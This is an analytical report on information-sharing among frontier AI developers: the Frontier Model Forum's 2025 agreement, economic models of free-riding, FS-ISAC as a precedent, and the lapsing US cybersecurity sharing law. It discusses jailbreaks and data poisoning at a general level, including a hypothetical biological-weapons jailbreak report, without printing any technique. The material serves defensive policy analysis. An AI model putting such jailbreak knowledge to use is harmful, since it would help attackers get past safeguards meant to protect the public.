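# Information-sharing agreements among frontier AI developers on threats and vulnerabilities

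## Why rival AI developers would share threat information, and why they might not

Under information-sharing agreements, frontier AI developers, which compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, tell one another about attacks on their models, faults in their safeguards, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The main agreement dates from March 2025 and covers the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its text is not public.

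Much of what a developer knows about these dangers comes from running its own models. When customers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer's staff can see which accounts tried to misuse it, what they typed and whether the safeguards held, but competitors cannot. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave a House subcommittee two examples of misuse in his *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). In the first, taken from a Google report, an attacker wrote malware that called on general-purpose AI models to generate malicious functions on demand. In the second, taken from an Anthropic report, fairly unskilled criminals built ransomware with AI and sold it. If either company had kept quiet, its rivals might have learned of the method only when they encountered it themselves.

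A developer also knows where its own defences have failed. Staff and outsiders find jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and for a while the developer may be the only company that knows a particular jailbreak works. Before release, developers also test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. A worrying result matters to competitors too, because their next model may well have the same ability.

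These companies now exchange such knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic launched it on July 26, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic join forces to promote safe AI development* (2023). In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders gave it the task of establishing "trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's news list, and it still had six members when Meserole testified in June 2026.

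### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a brief, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which serve different purposes. Its definition is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use "information sharing" for any flow of news about AI dangers.

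| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
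| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

A developer's testers might find a phrasing that gets an unreleased model to help with one step in growing a pathogen, then fix the fault within a week with no harm done. A law that requires companies to report only actual harm would not cover this case, even though the same phrasing might work on other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels suit such near-misses better than mandatory reporting. It also warns lawmakers against making disclosure in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

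That argument favours the FMF's members, the companies that reporting laws would bind, but it is still a reasonable one about incentives. However, if companies share a near-miss only among themselves, no public authority learns of it unless one of them decides to pass it on. The FMF will not report near-misses under any legal duty, since it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides of the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute.

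### What pooling can add

Suppose, for illustration, that three firms each detect 40% of the methods attackers use, and that their detections are independent, so one firm missing a method doesn't make another more likely to miss it. The probability that all three miss a given method is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Together they therefore detect 78.4% of methods, nearly double what each detects alone. If all three detect the same 40%, however, sharing doesn't increase the number of methods any of them can detect.

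Real developers presumably fall somewhere in between. They test for similar things with similar tools, so their findings tend to overlap, but their different products and customers attract different attackers. The most valuable partner is therefore one that sees what the others don't, which may not be the one with the most information to share.

The same arithmetic gives diminishing returns as more firms join. A second independent firm adds 24 percentage points and a third adds 14.4, while a sixth adds only about three, bringing the group's detection rate to about 95%. The gains also depend on how much each firm detects on its own. If one firm detects 80% of methods and two others detect 10% each, all independently, the pool reaches 83.8%. Each weak firm gains almost 74 points, while the strong firm gains less than four despite supplying nearly all of what the others receive. A leading developer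 with a large security team could reasonably question whether sharing is worth the effort.

Learning about an attack method helps a developer only if the method would also have worked on its own model and its engineers can respond in time. The arguments so far assume that detection is enough. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against over-sharing, because reports without context or priority take up recipients' time and make the few important ones harder to find.

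### The free-riding problem

A firm that finds a flaw has paid for the search. If it tells its rivals, they benefit without paying, and the firm has admitted to a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum says that fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability discourage sharing. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, though the companies disagree about this. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for safety coordination, which OpenAI's policy chief called unnecessary.

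Shared information can also leak. In January 2003, the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting internet security flaws, after accusing it of passing NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties that included potential competitors (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*).

Sharing can collapse even if none of this happens. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed why with a model of two firms. Each firm chooses an amount x to spend on security and passes a fraction θ of the resulting knowledge to the other. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P₁, falls as its own spending rises and as it receives more from firm 2, an amount equal to θ₂x₂. With L₁ as the loss from a breach, firm 1 tries to minimize its total expected cost:

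P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Passing knowledge on costs the sender nothing directly. There are no leaks, lawsuits or lost customers in the model.

If an outside body sets and enforces the fraction of its knowledge that each firm must share, sharing lowers both firms' costs. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of received knowledge protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $10 by itself and must share half of what it learns, each will spend $6.67 and receive the equivalent of $3.33, which leaves it as secure as before for a third less money. The firms still spend less than would be best for them jointly, because neither counts the benefit of its spending to the other.

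Now let each firm choose its own fraction, and let the other see that choice before either decides what to spend. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 needs less security work of its own and cuts back. But firm 1 was living partly off firm 2's work. Its openness comes back to it as a thinner inflow and a higher total cost, so it does better by sharing less, and firm 2 reasons in the same way. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. (Strictly, a firm that already receives nothing has nothing to lose by giving. Any small cost of sharing, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, is enough to tip it to zero.)

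This problem also affects firms that know different things. When firms' detections are independent, their miss rates multiply, and Gordon and colleagues work through a breach function of this form. With a potential loss of 100 and received knowledge worth 3, a firm cuts its own spending from 9 to 4 while its chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. Sharing makes the firm richer and safer, but each firm still has a reason to hold back.

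They also construct a case with the opposite result, in which the recipient cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. The trade looks worse for AI because L₁ counts only the firm's own losses. If someone uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, much of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients.

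### Conditions under which rivals share

The no-sharing result depends on several assumptions, and frontier AI developers may not meet all of them.

One assumption is that a rival's information never makes a firm's own security spending more productive. If it did, firm 2 would spend more when firm 1 shared, and firm 1 would gain from having shared. Gordon and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote, as unrealistic, but it seems more plausible for AI. A company with a team ready to train and test safeguards on a rival's working jailbreaks gets more from each hour the team works. Sharing of that kind could sustain itself, while a bare warning that lets the recipient skip a search would encourage free-riding.

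The model also assumes that a firm's losses don't depend on what happens to its rival. Gordon and colleagues made this assumption deliberately, to set aside the obvious point that a firm has a reason to stay silent if it gains customers when a competitor is breached. A scandal at one AI developer may send its customers to another, which would discourage sharing. It may instead lead to regulation of all developers, and a developer that expects this has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid the scandal.

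Finally, nobody in the model rewards sharing or enforces a promise to share. Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for other members' actual losses, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. Each firm would then act as though its partners' losses were its own. To set the charge, though, the body would have to verify those losses and know how spending affects each member's risk of a breach. Such figures seem very hard to produce for a jailbreak that might help with a biological weapon. Gordon and colleagues also list subsidies, insurance and regulation as remedies, but do not work them out.

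Little field evidence was available at the time to test the theory. In a 2002 trade-magazine survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange cyber threat information. These results fit the theory, but many of the companies may have had no ISAC to tell.

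Gal-Or and Ghose reached nearly the opposite conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then both set prices. A rival's sharing can raise demand for a firm's own product, because buyers put more trust in a company that learns from others' breaches. Under that assumption, sharing and investment reinforce each other: when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. Close competitors share more than distant ones, and large firms more than small ones. This is because when a firm shares, demand for its rival's product grows, the rival raises its prices, and the firm that shared can then raise its own. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want legislation that permits sharing while preventing collusion on price. Even under assumptions that favor sharing, the firms share less than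 would maximize their joint profits, and the level best for society is higher still.

Without the boost to demand, the firms in this model share nothing. So it matters whether AI developers' customers reward sharing, which they can do only if they can see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of February 2026, describes the exchange among the Forum's members as confidential. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can find out that both belong to the FMF, but it cannot easily find out which of them contributes information. Any commercial reward is therefore for membership, and a company could get it while sharing very little.

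The incentive to share is weaker still when costs grow with sales. If shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost per unit, the rival can cut its prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms then behave more like the free-riders of the earlier model. Running a filter that checks every prompt is one such cost, because it rises with use.

The six may keep sharing because they deal with one another repeatedly. In both models each firm decides how much to share only once, whereas real companies can cut off a member that takes without giving, provided they notice. Gordon and colleagues let each firm observe how much the other shares, and Gal-Or and Ghose assume that whatever a firm shares is true. But an AI developer that posts nothing for three months may have found nothing or may have withheld what it found, and the other five may be unable to tell which.

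## Cybersecurity information sharing centers as the model

Since 1999, many banks have exchanged warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), even though they compete with one another and have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. In comments to Jen Easterly when she ran the federal cybersecurity agency, the American Bankers Association described FS-ISAC as one of the first ISACs and the one other sectors have tried to replicate. At the time, it had nearly 7,000 members, 4,600 of them US financial institutions. The idea came from government. In Presidential Decision Directive 63, signed in May 1998, President Clinton encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to set up a center of this kind.

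### How FS-ISAC handles a report

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products can take part, but they can't use the members' chat or the application where members post threat reports. A US bank or credit union with less than $1 billion in assets can sign up to receive only critical alerts. The rules exclude regulators, except for authorized staff who need the information to protect their own systems. A bank would presumably hesitate to describe a break-in if its supervisor could read the post.

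FS-ISAC members pay annual fees by tier, which determines how many employees get accounts for threat reports and whether an automated feed is included or costs extra. Members at every tier may submit reports, but none has to, so FS-ISAC is open to free-riding too. It offers one modest incentive to share, which is that it considers how much a person has shared when it picks members for the regional committees that set the sector's threat level. Its staff check where each report came from, so they can see which firms contribute, but other members generally can't.

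Suppose an employee of a regional bank opens an infected attachment, and the bank's security staff notice the malware contacting an unfamiliar internet address. They now have two threat indicators: the address and the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies that exact file. They enter both in SHARE, FS-ISAC's application for threat reports, with a note on how the attack began.

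FS-ISAC's software confirms who sent the report, extracts the indicators, and compares them with earlier reports and with threat data that FS-ISAC buys. An analyst then assesses the submission, and FS-ISAC sends an alert to the relevant groups of members, which it sorts by region, tier or shared interest. The alert doesn't name the bank unless the bank has agreed. In the rules of its separate forum for central banks and regulators, FS-ISAC explains that it offers anonymity because contributors need faith that their submissions "will pose no competitive threat".

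A second bank that subscribes to the automated feed may be able to act before anyone there has read the alert. Its systems receive the indicators in STIX, a standard language for describing cyber threats, through TAXII, a standard for exchanging those descriptions between machines. Its firewall can then block the address. Its staff can also search past network records for the address and may discover that the same attacker got in last week.

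The first bank sets how widely its report may be shared by giving it one of four colors. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* defines the colors as shown below.

| Marking | When a source uses it | Who may see the information |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Misuse could harm someone's privacy, reputation or operations | Only the audience the source specifies |
| AMBER | Recipients need support to act on it, but wider sharing carries risk | The recipient's own staff who need to know, and service providers under a duty of confidentiality |
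| GREEN | The whole community would benefit from knowing | Members, trusted government and infrastructure partners, and contracted service providers, but not through public channels |
| WHITE | Little or no foreseeable risk of misuse | Anyone, subject to copyright |

A report without a color counts as AMBER. FS-ISAC passes members' information to government partners only with the originator's permission. A firm that leaves FS-ISAC must still observe the AMBER and RED limits. A company under a subpoena or court order may still have to hand over a report, though it should try to warn FS-ISAC first so that those affected can object.

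The members also accept antitrust limits. They may not discuss any firm's prices, sales, terms or plans, and each must decide alone how to act on what it learns. The board can expel a member that breaks these rules.

### What the 2015 Act protects, and until when

FS-ISAC can bind its members by contract, but it can't stop outsiders from suing them or regulators from penalizing them. Congress addressed those risks in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". According to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026), an indicator describes or identifies vulnerabilities, tools and procedures that attackers may use to compromise information systems. A defensive measure is an action or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates such a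 threat.

Companies that share or receive this information as the Act requires have a defense against lawsuits over it. Competitors may exchange it for cybersecurity purposes without breaching antitrust law, but the Act does not permit price-fixing or exchanging future business plans. When a company gives indicators to the federal government, the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. Agencies may not use them to regulate or bring enforcement actions over the company's lawful activities, though they may draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

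In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described such sharing as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Act's antitrust protection goes further because it changes the law itself while the Act is in effect, rather than describing how officials intend to enforce the law.

Congress set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again in 2026, before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding measure then extended it to December 11, 2026, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date on November 23. The Act is in force at the start of December 2026 but will lapse a third time on the 11th unless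 Congress acts.

Members of both parties support a longer renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A longer renewal could also pass as part of the annual defense bill. The House version would extend the Act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want to keep that extension. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, after a vote to start failed 50–46 in July.

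Such short extensions make it hard for companies to plan. A firm can keep sharing during a lapse, but without the Act's protection its lawyers have to consider each exchange. Industry groups have also warned that a lapse would threaten Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which depends on the Act.

Even while it is in force, the Act seems to cover only some of what AI developers want to share. An attacker's address is a cyber threat indicator whether the target is a bank or an AI company. It is less clear that a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin would count, because nobody has broken into a computer or stolen data. A finding that a new model is unusually good at biology seems even less likely to count. The House provision would add a definition of AI and address AI tools used for cybersecurity, but this would not obviously settle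 either case.

### What audits of federal sharing found

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) sends most of its alerts only to its members, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a similar federal exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016 and distributes machine-readable threat indicators free to agencies, companies and ISACs that sign up. Congress required inspectors general to review sharing under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 every two years.

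The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
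| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two participants account for the largest recent changes in the total. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million entries stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

The 2024 total also overstates the recovery. It is the sum of three collections, with about 4.96 million entries open to all participants, 5.32 million for federal agencies, and a few thousand in a third. The new platform's share works out at roughly 4.4 million entries in each of the two large collections, which suggests that it sent the same material to both and that the total counts it twice. Without that platform, the program would have carried about 1.5 million entries in 2024, some 40% more than the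 year before, rather than ten times as many.

CISA has had trouble with its own figures before. It reported a rise of more than 162% in indicators between 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm it. CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018, its staff had no direct access to the databases, and officials told auditors that the system couldn't count distinct indicators.

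The auditors spoke to three federal and five non-federal participants, who generally found the information inconsistently useful. Most indicators came without enough context to act on. An entry might list an address but not why it was dangerous or whether an attacker still used it. Some entries were false alarms, and a firm that trusted them could block harmless traffic. Eight participants is a small sample, but the intelligence community's inspector general had also reported that the program passed on raw, unvetted information. The Homeland Security auditors had found the same problems in their review of 2017 and 2018.

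Yet those auditors also judged that CISA had properly classified a sample of indicators and shared them adequately and on time. CISA could thus meet the Act's basic requirements while sending material that many participants couldn't use. Similarly, the number of reports shared through an AI exchange, or a statement that its members followed the procedure, wouldn't show whether members could use the reports.

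In March 2022 CISA upgraded the system, adding fields for context and a score that indicates whether other sources support an entry. By the 2025 review, users could handle the volume but struggled to find what mattered to their own sector. DHS OIG asked 135 private participants for feedback, and only 10 replied. Those 10 found the program useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The program costs about $1 million a month to run.

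The inspector general's 2024 report also linked the fall in participation to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data, according to The Record. The required machine format speeds up delivery but excludes some organizations that have information to report. Smaller firms and agencies lack the staff to convert their findings into it, and the system can't use the written reports they could email instead.

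Other reviews of the 2015 Act are more favorable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and nonfederal organizations. It added that nonfederal organizations previously had no readily available way to share threat information. Banks had already used FS-ISAC for 16 years, so this can't be literally true of them, but it may be fair for organizations without an established center.

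In 2023 and 2024, the Treasury's office for the financial sector sent out 118 written products, including 61 circulars and 27 notices of specific indicators, and held monthly threat briefings. A bank's security team could read all 118 products, which nobody could do with ten million machine entries. Treasury OIG judged the department's sharing adequate and found no barriers that harmed it, though officials reported some difficulty in receiving information. The auditors checked policies, classification, timeliness and the removal of personal data. Neither they nor the Homeland Security reviews measured whether recipients stopped attacks because of the information they received.

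The auditors do mention one case with a concrete result. After attackers tampered with SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network management product, shared indicators led CISA and a US military cyber unit to analyze the malware and trace its origins. This shows that good technical information can help investigators, but not how often it does. There is still little evidence of how much harm cyber sharing as a whole prevents, which is what matters most.

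### Addresses, jailbreaks and capability warnings

Of the information banks share, attackers' network addresses are the easiest for AI developers to share too. If one developer bans a group that opened accounts with stolen payment cards, another can search its own accounts for the same cards or addresses without knowing anything about the first company's models. Developers could use signatures of the malware Meserole described in the same way. STIX and TAXII would suit such indicators well. Like banks, developers would have to exchange them quickly, because attackers can easily change addresses, and take care with customers' personal data.

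Jailbreaks are less suited to this kind of sharing. A jailbreak exploits how a developer trained a particular model and what filters surround it, so it may work on one company's model and fail on another's. A developer that receives one has to test it before knowing whether anything needs fixing, whereas a bank that receives a malicious address can block it without testing it.

If the jailbreak does work, there may be no clean patch. A software company can often correct the faulty code and send the fix to every customer. An AI developer can train its model to refuse the prompt or add a filter that looks for it, but an attacker may get past either by rewording the request. A filter broad enough to catch the rewordings will probably also block some legitimate users, such as toxicology students.

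Circulating jailbreaks is also riskier than circulating malicious addresses, because a thief can use a working jailbreak immediately against any model still open to it but learns little of practical use from a list of addresses. The RED marking limits distribution to named recipients, but someone at each company still has to test the prompt, and every additional tester could leak it. FS-ISAC accepts reports of software vulnerabilities that are not yet public, which resemble jailbreaks more closely than addresses do. However, one software maker's fix can protect everyone who installs it, whereas each AI developer has to repair its own model.

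The federal audits also suggest that recipients need context. For a jailbreak, that means the model version, the number of attempts, the safeguards that were switched on and the harmful material the model produced. These details help a rival reproduce the fault, but they also expose how the sender's defenses work and where they fail, so companies would often be most reluctant to share the most useful reports.

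Capability warnings depart furthest from the banking model because they describe the developer's own product, whereas a bank reporting an attack describes what a criminal did to it. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in network software, rivals learn that the ability is within reach, may be able to guess when the model will go on sale, and have a reason to catch up. FS-ISAC's antitrust rules bar members from discussing a company's plans at all. AI developers that copied those rules word for word could be unable to give some of the warnings they most want to exchange.

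A 2026 legal analysis published by Mondaq similarly likens the exchange of threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and treats discussions of capabilities and release timing as closer to what antitrust law restricts. This distinction only addresses legal risk, and a jailbreak that carries little legal risk to share can still be hard to use and dangerous to pass around.

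A capability warning also gives the recipient nothing to block, so the natural response is to run the same test on its own model. A developer could therefore share the test without its score, which would reveal less about its product. But a rival that doesn't know the result has less reason to run the test quickly.

The size of the group also matters. Among thousands of financial firms, leaving a name off an alert hides the sender well. In a group of six AI developers, each recipient knows that the report came from one of five others, and an excerpt of the model's reply may be enough to identify which. A small group also depends heavily on each member. Even CISA lost most of its indicators when a single agency left. However, six security teams can telephone one another to ask what a report means, which would supply the context that CISA's users lacked, though the sender would have to give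 up its anonymity to answer.

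## The Frontier Model Forum agreement of March 2025

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers over the previous year to define what the firms would share and to set up the legal protections they needed. Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part.

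Outsiders know the agreement only through descriptions of it. The Frontier Model Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public documents: the announcement, a progress update from February 2026 and a brief from May 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) calls the agreement a "side agreement" to which all members are party. The phrase suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership, so a company could perhaps join the FMF without signing it.

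In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described the exchange as a pilot among its six members.

### What the companies may share

Anything a company shares must fall into one of three categories.

**Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. The FMF's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). According to the February update, members may share "artifacts", presumably the working prompts themselves, as well as information about such flaws.

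**Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or manipulate it. A company might name a group it suspects, describe the route an attacker took, or pass on threat indicators such as network addresses.

**Capabilities of concern** are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action.

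Read literally, the threats category covers attacks on AI models but not attacks that criminals carry out with them. A spy who tries to steal a model clearly fits, but the unskilled ransomware makers in Meserole's testimony fit less easily. If they tricked the model into helping, the trick is a vulnerability and they arguably manipulated the model. If they asked ordinary coding questions through ordinary accounts and the model answered, a company could report only that its model can help with ransomware, and would have to argue that this could cause large-scale harm. The companies may well read the category more broadly.

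The agreement's scope is also narrowed by its purpose, which the FMF says is to manage key risks to national security and public safety. A jailbreak that makes a model write insults meets the definition of a vulnerability because it bypasses a safeguard, but it hardly endangers the public. The information must also concern dangers unique to frontier AI, so an ordinary fault in a company's web server seems to belong in the channels that software companies already use.

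Antitrust concerns can narrow the discussion further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI has confirmed sharing information through the FMF about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms. But Meserole said that antitrust law had forced a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that the FMF had not discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript Hendrix published as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

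### Why the agreement limits use

Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which keeps documents away from competitors, this agreement shares information among competitors, and what helps them defend their models may also help them sell their products. If a company shares the questions it uses to test for dangerous biological knowledge, a rival could train a model on them and make it better at biology. A report on a group of banned accounts can show how the sender detects abuse, which the sender may regard as a competitive advantage.

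Sharing can also put trade secret rights at risk. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that gave its testing methods to five rivals with no binding restriction might struggle to claim them as trade secrets later.

The color markings that banks use do not solve this problem, because they control who may see a report but not how readers use it. Banks rarely need limits on use, since knowing a malicious network address doesn't help a bank compete for customers. The FMF's agreement therefore also limits the purposes for which recipients may use what they receive. The FMF's May 2026 brief lists nine of these covered uses.

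| Covered use | What a recipient may do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build up intelligence, such as signs of a break-in and profiles of attackers | Safety and security purposes only |
| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development, for example by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Safety-specific work, such as closing known safety gaps |
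| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats | Safety and security incidents |
| Model evaluations | Inform automated benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model | Finding and reducing safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Improve defenses against known attack methods | Safety and security purposes only |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations of capability and safety | No further limit |
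| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures | Direct relation to AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that detect anomalous behavior, unauthorized access or misuse | Safety and security purposes only |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | Assessments relevant to safety and security |

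Recipients may use the information only in these nine ways. The FMF does not publish a list of forbidden uses, but this limit implies that a company may not use a rival's report in advertising or a sales pitch, or to set prices, plan products or choose a release date. It also implies that a company may not train on the material to make its model generally more capable.

This line is hardest to draw in training. A company that trains its model to refuse a jailbreak reported by a rival has plainly made the model safer. But if it also adjusts the filter so that fewer legitimate biologists get refusals, it has improved both the safeguard and the product, and no engineer could say which improvement came from the rival's report.

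Safety research is the most loosely defined of the nine uses and could cover much of what a large AI laboratory does. Researchers normally want to publish, but the FMF has not said whether a recipient may publish work based on a rival's confidential report, or whether the rival must first agree.

The agreement also relies on what the FMF calls its legal and technical infrastructure, which it says protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance. The FMF gives no details of the technical part, such as where shared material is stored or who can open it. The brief says that the FMF brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions, so the people reading this material are probably safety and security engineers rather than product managers. But no public document requires a company to keep those engineers away from product work, and they will still remember what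 they have read if they change projects.

### A hypothetical jailbreak report

Suppose testers at company A find a prompt that defeats the company's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The prompt works in 60 of 100 attempts, and nobody outside A seems to know about it.

The prompt is within the agreement's scope because jailbreaks are the FMF's first example of a vulnerability and biological weapons are among the risks the agreement is meant to manage. If A's biologists judge that the model's answers would really help someone make a weapon, A also has a capability of concern to report. A could share the prompt but not that judgment, since nothing public obliges it to share either. If an outsider had found the prompt first and used it, the details of that person's account would probably count as threat information too.

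Developer A decides to share the prompt, the success rate and the model version. It withholds the model's answers because they would be dangerous no matter who had them and would show its rivals how capable the model is in biology.

Company B tries the prompt on its own model, where it works in 25 of 100 attempts. B's engineers then write a few thousand variations and fine-tune the model to refuse them. They train a filter to recognize the same approach and add the prompt to the tests that B's next model must pass. They also search past conversations for users who have tried something similar. If they find one, B has a threat of its own to report. The covered uses allow all these steps.

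B may not tell a hospital choosing between the two companies that A's model gives dangerous answers about pathogens, or advertise that its own model resists an attack that A's does not. If the prompt works partly because it gets a model to follow long laboratory procedures unusually well, B's engineers still may not use that technique to improve their model's performance in ordinary lab work, because none of the nine covered uses allows it.

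Other cases are harder. B may wonder whether company C's model has the same weakness. The agreement limits B's vulnerability assessments to its own systems, but the wording on model evaluations doesn't specify whose models a recipient may evaluate. Or B's marketing staff, who have never heard of A's report, may truthfully advertise that the new model passed all the company's biological safety tests. One of those tests came from A, so it is unclear whether B has used A's information in its marketing.

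A has little chance of catching most violations. It would notice if B mentioned A's weakness in an advertisement, but it can't see B's training data. If B guessed from the model version in A's report that A was about to launch a product, and brought its own launch forward, A would probably never find out why. Unless the agreement gives A or the FMF a right to inspect, the companies have to trust one another to obey the limits that matter most commercially.

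### What remains undisclosed

The FMF has not said whether anyone has such a right, or how it checks that recipients keep to the covered uses. It also has not published the agreement's text, so several other basic questions remain open.

One open question is whether members ever have to share anything. The announcement refers to "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing", and the February update says the agreement "enables" signatories to share. Both phrases suggest that each company decides each time. But a contract signed voluntarily can still impose duties, such as reporting the most serious flaws. Amazon's own safety policy doesn't settle the question. In the policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon promises to use bodies such as the FMF to share threat patterns and indicators, along with responses and mitigations "where appropriate", which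 is presumably for Amazon to decide.

If there is a duty, its deadline is unknown. In the hypothetical, A could warn the others on the day it found the prompt or six months later, after fixing its own model and launching the next one. Both would count as sharing, but only the early warning would help B much.

It is also unclear who decides whether a report falls within the three categories. It could be the sender, a member of the FMF's staff, or a committee of the companies' lawyers. A cautious lawyer could exclude borderline cases, such as the ransomware sellers, that an engineer might include. If the FMF's staff also judged disputes over misuse, they would be ruling on the conduct of companies that help pay for their work.

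FS-ISAC, the banks' sharing center, answers comparable questions in rules that anyone can read.

| Question | FS-ISAC | FMF agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do recipients learn who sent a report? | Only if the sender agrees | Undisclosed |
| How far may a report travel? | The sender chooses a color, and AMBER applies by default | Only to member firms at first; limits inside each firm undisclosed |
| May it go to government? | Yes, with the originator's permission | Undisclosed; the FMF is exploring sharing with government |
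| What still binds a company that leaves? | The AMBER and RED limits | Undisclosed |
| What can happen to a member that breaks the rules? | The board can expel it | Undisclosed |

Some of these gaps may reflect legal uncertainty rather than reluctance to publish. In his testimony, Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to disclose sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily. Until it does, company lawyers may have trouble writing a firm rule on passing reports to officials.

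### The case for narrow scope and the objection to secrecy

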